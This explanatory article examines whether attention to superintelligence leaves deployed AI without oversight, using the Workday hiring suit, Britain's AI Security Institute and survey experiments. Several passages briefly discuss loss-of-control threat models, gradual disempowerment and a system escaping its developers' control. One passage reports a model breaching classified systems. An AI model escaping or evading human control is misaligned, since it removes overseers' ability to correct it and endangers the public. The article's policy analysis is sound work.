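# Who oversees the AI already in use? The gap between present harms and planning for superintelligence

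## What it means to say that deployed AI is ungoverned

Deployed AI is artificial intelligence that people, firms or governments use now, such as software that ranks job applications, scores borrowers or answers questions in a chat window. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, does not exist yet. Researchers and governments worry about both, and for about a decade they have argued over which deserves more of their time. Some critics hold that deployed AI is already damaging identifiable people and organisations ("present harm"), that nobody is effectively in charge of this AI, and that planning for superintelligence helps keep things that way.

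The complaint that deployed AI is ungoverned comes in several versions. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, is more concerned with what governments can no longer see or steer. It helps to distinguish three claims: the descriptive claim that deployed AI lacks effective oversight, the causal claim that attention to superintelligence is one reason for this, and the practical claim that new institutions or roles could provide that oversight.

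A person can accept some of these claims without the others. Kim accepts the descriptive claim but attributes the gap to private ownership of AI. Federal agencies and universities laid the foundations of the internet, so the American government was involved from the start. But private firms built the large AI models with their own capital (nearly 90 percent of notable models released in 2024 came from industry), and governments lost track of where the technology was going. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) listed more mundane causes: computer scientists have few links with government, much of the technology world distrusts regulation on principle, and private salaries keep experts out of public service. On either account, a government that stopped thinking about superintelligence would be no better at overseeing a hiring tool.

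The causal claim, usually called crowding out, is that attention, money or legal effort devoted to one kind of risk reduces what goes to another. It is the hardest of the three claims to establish. A legislature that debates extinction and neglects hiring software is an example of crowding out only if it would probably have dealt with the software otherwise. The practical claim can fail even if the other two hold, since an existing agency with authority over employers may need only staff and instructions.

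### The rejected applicant

"Oversight" is a loose word, and a case can look governed or ungoverned depending on which bit of it one looks at. Effective oversight, as the term is used here, has five parts:

1. a rule that covers the conduct;
2. a body responsible for applying the rule;
3. information about what the system did, available to that body and to the people affected;
4. power to act on the information, by investigating, ordering changes or imposing penalties;
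5. a remedy for whoever suffered the harm.

The list is this reference's own device for comparing cases. No court or statute uses it.

Suppose a fifty-year-old American woman applies for a hundred jobs, meets the same brand of hiring software each time, and is rejected every time. If she suspects the software of discriminating, she can turn to laws that predate it. US law forbids employers to discriminate by age, race, sex or disability, and judges have been willing to apply it to algorithms. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants brought in 2023 against a company whose human-resources software many large employers use. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the newly amended claims proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of those claims is that the software screens people out through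 "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

She also has a responsible body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on discrimination at work.

A rejected applicant sees the refusal but no score. Surveys find that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI in hiring, yet there has been little litigation. Experts cited by Claims Journal think one reason is that many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI. Applicants who do sue face the same problem in court. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the Workday case. Drawing on the filings, Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that each must show that the company's AI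 "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and that Workday says there is no evidence it did. Workday also says that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides which features to switch on, so someone who applied to a hundred employers could hardly know which features each had switched on.

The natural legal theory against a hiring algorithm is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using that theory, and the EEOC's guidance on applying it to hiring software has also gone, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The EEOC still exists, but the order limits its power to act against hiring algorithms. The order did not stop private suits, and about three weeks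 later Judge Lin gave the age claim against Workday preliminary approval to proceed as a group action.

The remedy exists but is slow. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims. If the judge agrees, the action will become individual suits, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. By then the case will be in its fourth or fifth calendar year without a ruling on whether the software discriminated. Suing a large company alone is seldom worth the cost for one person who lost one job, so many would probably drop their claims if the group were broken up.

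A rule covers the applicant, and an agency is responsible for enforcing it. But she has very little information, a 2025 order bars the agency from using its best legal theory, and any remedy may arrive years late. Superintelligence seems to have played no part in this. The order concerned civil-rights enforcement in general, not AI.

### Missing laws and idle ones

"Ungoverned" can describe at least four situations. There may be no law. There may be a law that officials do not enforce. Federal agencies now treat disparate impact roughly this way, and New York City's hiring-algorithm law has drawn the same complaint. A legislature may have passed a law that is not yet in force. Connecticut's SB 5, which stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, took effect only on 1 October 2026, Mills reports. Finally, officials may enforce a law that does nothing for the victim,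 because a civil penalty goes to the government and not to the applicant who was denied the job.

These problems need different fixes. A new law is needed only where none exists. An unenforced law needs inspectors, or political permission for them to work, and a law without a remedy needs an amendment that lets people sue or claim compensation. The claim that attention to superintelligence crowds out action on present harms also fits some of these problems better than others. Legislative time is scarce, so a bill on extreme risks could plausibly displace a bill on hiring. It is much less clear how a debate about superintelligence would stop a city inspector from opening a complaint, and showing that it did would require evidence that staff or money had been diverted.

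### Rules about uses and rules about models

Where a law does exist, much depends on what triggers it. A use-based rule, such as the Connecticut provision, applies because of what somebody does with an AI system. That provision covers employers facing discrimination claims, whether the software behind the decision was a large language model or a simple keyword filter. A model-based rule applies because of how powerful a model is or who develops it, whatever the use. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, proposed a rule of this kind. The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not.

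Each kind of rule misses some cases. One of the Workday features at issue compares a CV with a job posting. This does not require a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), so a rule with a GPT-4 threshold could fail to cover it at all. A hiring law does not apply to the training of a very powerful model that a company has not yet sold to anyone.

Whether people worry about present harm or superintelligence is a poor guide to whether they favor use-based or model-based rules. Kim, who writes about the public interest in AI as it now spreads, wants governments to set the terms on which automated decisions affect people's jobs, credit and benefits, but also wants standards of openness for how companies train and test frontier models. The pause letter's signatories asked for liability for harm that AI causes and for an auditing system, either of which could help the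 rejected applicant.

### How "near-term" and "long-term" became camps

The dispute over whether to focus on AI's present harms or on future superintelligence predates chatbots. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traced it to the disappointment of early AI research. Pioneers such as I. J. Good expected machines to match and surpass human ability. When these failed to appear, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to find grand predictions embarrassing. In the 2010s, machine learning improved sharply, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made worry about advanced AI respectable again. In a quick backlash, the researcher Andrew Ng compared this worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called the alarm a "distraction" from discrimination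 that algorithms were already causing.

Baum called the two sides "futurists" and "presentists" and looked for the source of their disagreement. Many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Since vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now, they conclude that a small chance of AI ending humanity outweighs almost anything happening today. Baum saw that this principle of equality can, awkwardly, lead someone to set aside racial bias in criminal sentencing because it may have little effect on the far future. Presentists distrust speculation and want to work on systems they can examine.

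Baum's 2016 article had already argued that the two sides could share a programme of persuading AI researchers to care about social effects, doing technical work to prevent unwanted side effects in any system, and building governments' capacity to make AI policy. The 2018 paper added the tactical point that policymakers at the time were more interested in near-term AI. Speakers at White House events in 2016 had urged attention to short-term concerns over general intelligence. This complicates the simple account in which talk of superintelligence crowded out present harms. If it later did so, it had to overcome policymakers' existing preference for near-term issues.

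Other researchers doubted the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and argued that the labels conflate how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how large they are. As a result, people argue past one another. For instance, the researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

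The objection seems right, and it applies to present harm too. Today's algorithms could cause injustice that lasts for generations, so the same harm can be both near-term and long-term, depending on the measure. A system already in use might also carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or very large damage. "Deployed AI" is a narrower label that means only that somebody is using the system. The size and certainty of the harm still have to be argued case by case.

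Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in strategic context*, drew attention to a neglected middle period in which AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. Baum (2020) developed the idea in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, which defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as what comes between. Baum hypothesised that at some point in this middle period both presentists and futurists would find the issues important, presentists because they would recognise their own concerns and futurists because the period shapes what follows. The alternative was a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

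Baum found mixed support for the hypothesis, strongest for governance institutions, because these tend to last. An agency founded to oversee today's systems may still be operating when much stronger ones arrive, so overseeing deployed AI may partly be preparation for superintelligence. The evidence was mostly analogy, though, and one of the analogies also shows that lasting institutions can become outdated. The permanent membership of the UN Security Council has lasted since 1945 and fits the present world badly. The boundaries have also moved since Baum drew them from the standpoint of 2019–2020. AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own would probably have counted as medium-term then, but they are now deployed.

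The pause letter appeared in March 2023, and Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that "longtermism", which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines as letting far-future effects dominate decisions over present concerns, ignores the actual harms of deployed systems. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also charged that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This was somewhat too strong, since the letter mentioned propaganda and proposed ways to identify synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues also endorsed. The charge was fair about exploited workers and the taking of data, which the letter did not mention.

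That summer the journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong. The two positions are compatible, since doomsday talk can do damage now and silence can still be reckless. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing both present and future risks. That is easy to agree with if concern can grow to cover both, but much harder if concern for one reduces concern for the other.

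## The argument that planning for superintelligence leaves present harms without oversight

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, published one of the fullest versions of the crowding-out argument in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. He treats fear of superintelligence as a political instrument. While people debate whether a future machine might wipe out humanity, he writes, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose bathroom breaks are monitored by a handheld device, or the content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. O'Sullivan regards these as ordinary political problems with ordinary remedies, but thinks that talk of superintelligence makes the remedies look quaint, because there seems little point in reorganising the workplace if work itself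 is about to disappear.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more philosophical case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermist calculations in which a small chance of extinction outranks every present concern. They concede that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but not while one side reasons in a way that always puts the other side's concerns last.

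Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at all intellectual tasks) is confused. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an early version of his argument, in which he identifies three fallacies in extinction scenarios: the notion of a "general" machine intelligence, the habit of attributing humanlike goals and a wish to survive to machines, and the assumption that superior calculation brings power. The subtitle of the later version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" digital governance. Mueller is an awkward ally for the other critics because he thinks the illusion diverts resources but also fears that it leads to overregulation. Someone who shares both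 views could stop worrying about superintelligence and still want fewer rules for deployed AI.

These writers describe several ways that planning for superintelligence could leave present harms without oversight, and each needs different evidence. Legislatures and funders have limited time and money, so work on future risks can displace work on present harms. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models leave out ordinary software. Developers gain authority as experts on a future danger. Politicians can promise future rules to excuse delay.

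### Limited time and money

O'Sullivan's evidence that effort has shifted is mostly a list of institutions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI. Even the EU's AI Act, which does regulate present harms, has a section on the systemic risks of general models. Loi and colleagues point to Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good). It has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its fellowship also placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI.

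This shows where attention went, but not where it would have gone otherwise. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in alignment, it might well have spent the money on malaria or farm animals, which it also funds, rather than on the harms of hiring software. The Insight Forums are also a poor example of extreme risks taking over the agenda. Of the nine forums, one dealt mainly with extreme risks, while others covered work, elections, privacy and high-impact uses of AI. When the four senators published their conclusions in May 2024, Congress had passed no broad law on any of these subjects.

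The moral arithmetic is more serious, because it would explain why someone might neglect present harms on purpose. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Counting a hundred trillion people who might live later, it saves 100 million, a benefit no hiring law could match. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are opinions collected in surveys, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips, and that one cannot simply add dignity and rights to such a sum. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled chains of cause and effect. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, and eroded democracies could fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone, yet longtermists give this route far less attention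 than misaligned AI.

The objection works against someone whose argument depends on the hundred trillion future people, but many of those now raising the alarm don't rely on them. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. If the chance is anywhere near that, a person who cared only about those now living would still rank the problem near the top. One can doubt the number, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to derive it, but that is a dispute about evidence rather than about how to weigh the unborn.

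Others deny that attention is a fixed quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. On this view, people worried about jobs or concentrated corporate power also have reason to support a delay. This is a fair point about motives, but extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and a pause in training frontier models would not by itself get a warehouse inspected. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments suggest that stories of AI catastrophe do not make the public care less about present harms, though that does not show whether planning for superintelligence diverts money from ministry budgets.

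### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has come closest to building the kind of institution O'Sullivan describes. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models that many other products run on. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. O'Sullivan writes that the institute's mandate centres on extreme, hypothetical risks, but according to The Independent, Sunak wanted it to explore everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

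Sector regulators, rather than the institute, are responsible for policing AI in British workplaces and banks. They apply their existing laws to it, as the Financial Conduct Authority does for lending and the data-protection regulator does for personal information. In February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to build up all these regulators' AI expertise, a tenth of the £100 million it had promised the taskforce. This comparison overstates the gap, because the £100 million paid for something new, while the £10 million added to ordinary budgets that regulators also spend on AI. The Financial Conduct Authority's ordinary budget, for example, comes from the firms it supervises.

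The institute's remit lost bias in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department stated that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle insisted the work "won't change", and that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that the focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's. Either the institute had been studying bias and would now stop, or the 2023 promise had not meant much. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The change was easy to miss from outside, and *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) still listed bias among the renamed institute's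 topics.

So bias did lose its place in a prominent public body, though not to superintelligence. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks that the new name should reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms with identifiable victims. Kyle also called the change part of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy", and a press release from his department (DSIT, 2025) linked the "reset" to a new government blueprint for AI and national renewal. People who worried about biased software gained nothing when ministers moved away from the language of AI safety.

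The institute has since grown in standing. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

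Still, the institute cannot make a company hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill for access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think has been under threat. Its website describes it as a research organisation within a government department, including on the page that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It supplies only one of the five parts of effective oversight, information, and mostly to the government. A British job applicant rejected by biased software could not have taken her case to the institute in 2023 or in 2026. When ministers dropped bias from its work, the country lost some research and a signal of official concern, but no enforcement.

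Probably very little of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. When ministers announced the taskforce in 2023, they also wanted it to build up Britain's own capability in foundation models, so industrial policy was the most likely rival for the funds. The October 2026 package also suggests this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the institute's £120 million alongside £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "cyber shield", £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to invest in British AI companies. It also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. If the Treasury had given the institute less, defence against hackers or a chip designer would have been a more natural recipient than an equality regulator. Evidence of crowding out would be something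 like a regulator's bid for AI staff that lost to the institute, and O’Sullivan does not offer an example.

### Thresholds that leave ordinary systems out

Biden's executive order required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Oldenburg and Papyshev complain that relying on this threshold equates scale with danger and reduces governance to technical containment, with too little attention to effects on labour or to what happens after a company releases a system. Like the pause letter's threshold, it also excludes simple hiring software. O'Sullivan infers that political attention goes to future systems while the laws that protect workers grow steadily less adequate.

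The inference is incomplete because a threshold exempts a system only from the duties attached to that threshold. American employers were subject to discrimination law before, during and after the executive order. The threshold could still do harm indirectly if legislators passed a law on frontier models, told voters they had dealt with AI, and did nothing further. That is plausible, and evidence for it would be a use-based bill that lost its sponsors or its place on the calendar after a model-based bill passed. The executive order is not evidence of this, because it also directed agencies to address discrimination.

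Use-based rules can also miss harms. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by intended use and places heavier duties on those in "high-risk" categories. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that a system in a low-risk category can do serious damage in a setting its designers did not foresee. They would rather have officials monitor systems continuously and reclassify them based on what they do.

People who worry about extreme risks can share that wish, and incident reporting is the usual example of a measure that serves both sides. When a company must tell a public body that its system has caused harm, that body gets evidence for a case today. The accumulated reports may also show that systems are becoming harder to control. How well this works depends on what counts as an incident. If the law counts only events that kill many people or cause very large financial losses, the body will not learn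 about a thousand wrongly rejected applicants. Staff may miss the few reports that matter most for future systems if the law counts every complaint. A duty to report harm regardless of the model's size avoids the threshold problem, but the reports still need staff to read them.

### Developers as experts on future danger

Workers, their union and a labour inspector know a good deal about the problems a warehouse algorithm causes, but much of the knowledge about losing control of a system that a handful of companies can build is held inside those companies. O'Sullivan thinks that executives exploit this when they pose as humanity's guardians. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) similarly finds that AGI's promoters present private developers as the rightful stewards of the future and regulation as obsolete. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds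 that the promise of AGI arriving soon skews many debates about AI's effects on society.

The British case gives this mechanism some support. An institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests has a reason not to offend them. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so two frontier developers will be substantial patrons of a public body that deals with AI risks. This doesn't prove that officials have been lenient with any company, but a financial regulator in the same position would raise concern.

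Loi and colleagues go further, arguing that extinction risk suits the companies because it threatens no revenue in the near term. Either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. This argument looked more convincing in 2025 than it does now. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of large technology companies, announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. A ban would clearly hurt companies whose stated aim is to build superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for one. This also casts doubt on the claim that superintelligence dominated politics in earlier years, since no politician of his standing had proposed to outlaw it.

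Warnings of extinction also come from people with no AI model to sell. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, cites the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He adds that company chiefs now prefer to obscure the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation. If Browne is right, developers gained authority from talk of extinction for a while, then found that it invited rules they did not want.

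### Promises of later rules

O'Sullivan observes that forecasters have long placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is near enough to justify immediate investment but distant enough to put off accountability. Loi and colleagues see a related tactic in the debate over energy. When the *Guardian* asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025 about the power that AI consumes, he replied that the benefits, even for climate alone, would far outweigh it. Those benefits would come later, and the assurance that they will comes from someone whose company is using the energy now.

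British governments have delayed in this way, though the rules they promised were for powerful models, not everyday software. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the institute that tests those models still had no power to compel anyone. In September 2026 the AI minister told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The promise to regulate the forerunners of superintelligence may have given ministers an answer when people asked about AI already in use. But Parliament has not passed those rules either, so if planning for superintelligence took time away from present harms, that time has not produced a law.

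Campaigners for a ban would agree that the government has delayed. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition, had set out the reasoning three months earlier in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, he argues, but today a government could still detect an attempt to build one. The attempt would take advanced chips that come almost entirely from one manufacturer in Taiwan, and data centres that draw as much power as a small city and show up on satellite images. Within a few years, better algorithms and hardware might shrink the necessary resources until monitoring becomes impossible, so he concludes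 that governments should agree on a ban while they can still enforce it.

The argument depends on the danger being serious and the opportunity to act closing, not on certainty about when superintelligence will arrive. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that uncertain risks can wait. It does not justify neglecting deployed AI, and Miotti does not claim that it does. He proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence work, which would need few of the same staff as labour inspection but would compete with it for a prime minister's time.

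Some people do rank extinction risk above present harms. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, David Krueger (2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Taken literally, "overriding" would justify the neglect that O'Sullivan fears. Yet Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit and others. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes part of the extinction risk to ordinary changes that accumulate slowly. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those functions, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, but together they could leave people unable to change course, even if no machine rebels.

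If Kulveit and colleagues are right, overseeing the algorithm that manages a warehouse is partly work on existential risk, and the two camps would have less to disagree about. But their argument is theoretical, and the systems it implies we should worry about only partly overlap with those causing harm now. A hiring tool that discriminates by age adds little to humanity's loss of control, while a perfectly fair tool that lets firms run without human managers might add a lot.

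### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take neither side. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but firms then have to build reliable products from it, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganize their work around those products. This takes much longer, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, people can keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for making policy.

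They therefore largely agree with O'Sullivan about where governments should look, but do not make his claims about motives. They also oppose some of the other camp's proposals, such as restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, which they think would concentrate power and make any single failure worse. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whether the danger comes from a highly capable model or a careless employee. In cybersecurity, for example, that means helping defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them, which is roughly the job of the £70 million vulnerability centre in Healey's package.

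Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Miotti about how reassuring slow adoption is. In June 2026 Miotti quoted the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Even if companies take decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, an attacker does not need to wait for them, and neither would a system that escaped its developers' control. Their account fits hiring software and medical devices much better than it fits weapons.

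### Other explanations for weak oversight

If fear of superintelligence did not cause the gap, Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of stories about AI risk is useful in looking for what did, mainly because it separates people whom O'Sullivan tends to group together. They took one text from each of three camps and compared how the texts portray the future, the social order, the role of science and the scope for human choice. *The Problem* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group concerned with extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, represented critics of present harms.

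Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy: a global off switch, free markets, or research led by the communities it affects. One text per camp is thin evidence, and that description does not fit DAIR very well, because saying that injustice will persist unless people resist it implies that they can. Oldenburg and Papyshev also admit that they cannot explain how such stories reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and the causal claim about superintelligence depends on that explanation.

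The difference between the first two camps matters because accelerationists dismiss fears of extinction, and recent American policy resembles their ideas. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order in full, ending both the reporting duties on the largest models and the instructions on discrimination. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that when Congress would not bar the states from regulating AI for a decade, Trump tried to stop them with another order that December. It describes him as accepting some regulation by March 2026, with the midterm elections approaching and voters uneasy about technology oligarchs. Deregulatory politics explains this sequence better than crowding out does. If planning for superintelligence had been drawing effort away from present harms, one would expect oversight of frontier models to have grown while other oversight shrank, but both shrank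 in January 2025. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 had separate causes.

Slow institutions could produce much the same gap without anyone intending it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the idea to robots that run on general AI models. Suppose a warehouse brings in robots to move goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Everyone keeps their job, so the employment figures stay the same, but the pace of work, the hours and the workers' autonomy may all change. Officials cannot respond to changes that their statistics do not record. Even when the changes are visible, labour agencies deal with jobs and firms, not with tasks inside a job, and help for workers usually arrives after they have lost the job. Liu stresses that many rules apply, but they cover different pieces of the problem and leave gaps between them.

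Slowness explains the case of O'Sullivan's warehouse worker rather well, and superintelligence has no part in that explanation. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because governments sometimes move fast. By Miotti's account, soon after Anthropic released a scaled-back version of Mythos to the public in 2026, the Trump administration used existing export controls to bar foreign nationals from its models, and the company had to disable the models. Officials have equally old powers over discrimination at work, but since 2025 they have chosen to use fewer of them. The difference is how urgent the harm looks to the people in charge, and threats to national security usually look more urgent, whether or not anyone mentions superintelligence.

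Lobbying is harder to see, and it can accompany either kind of talk. In June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for regulation. O'Sullivan could reasonably cite this as evidence that grand warnings and resistance to specific duties go together, but it does not show that the warnings secured the concessions. A company with expensive lawyers, dealing with a government anxious for investment, could have obtained the same concessions by talking only about competitiveness.

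Lack of staff is the explanation that overlaps most with crowding out. Regulators cannot examine a credit-scoring model without people who understand it, who are scarce and expensive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. An engineer who can find a flaw in a frontier model could probably also find one in a lender's software, so each hire might be a loss to the regulators. But if the engineer would otherwise have stayed at an AI company, the regulators lost nothing and the government gained. Settling this would require knowing where the institute's recruits worked before and what other public jobs they had considered.

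## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

One part of the crowding-out argument is easy to test. If stories about AI wiping out humanity make people care less about biased hiring software, people who have just read such stories should rate biased software as less of a problem than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran this test three times on a total of 10,800 people and found no consistent fall in concern. This is good evidence about newspaper readers' views, but most of O'Sullivan's examples concern institutions, which the experiments did not test.

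### The headline experiments

The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

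Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

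The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column is the P value after correcting for the number of hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance). Roughly, a value under 0.05 means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
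| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
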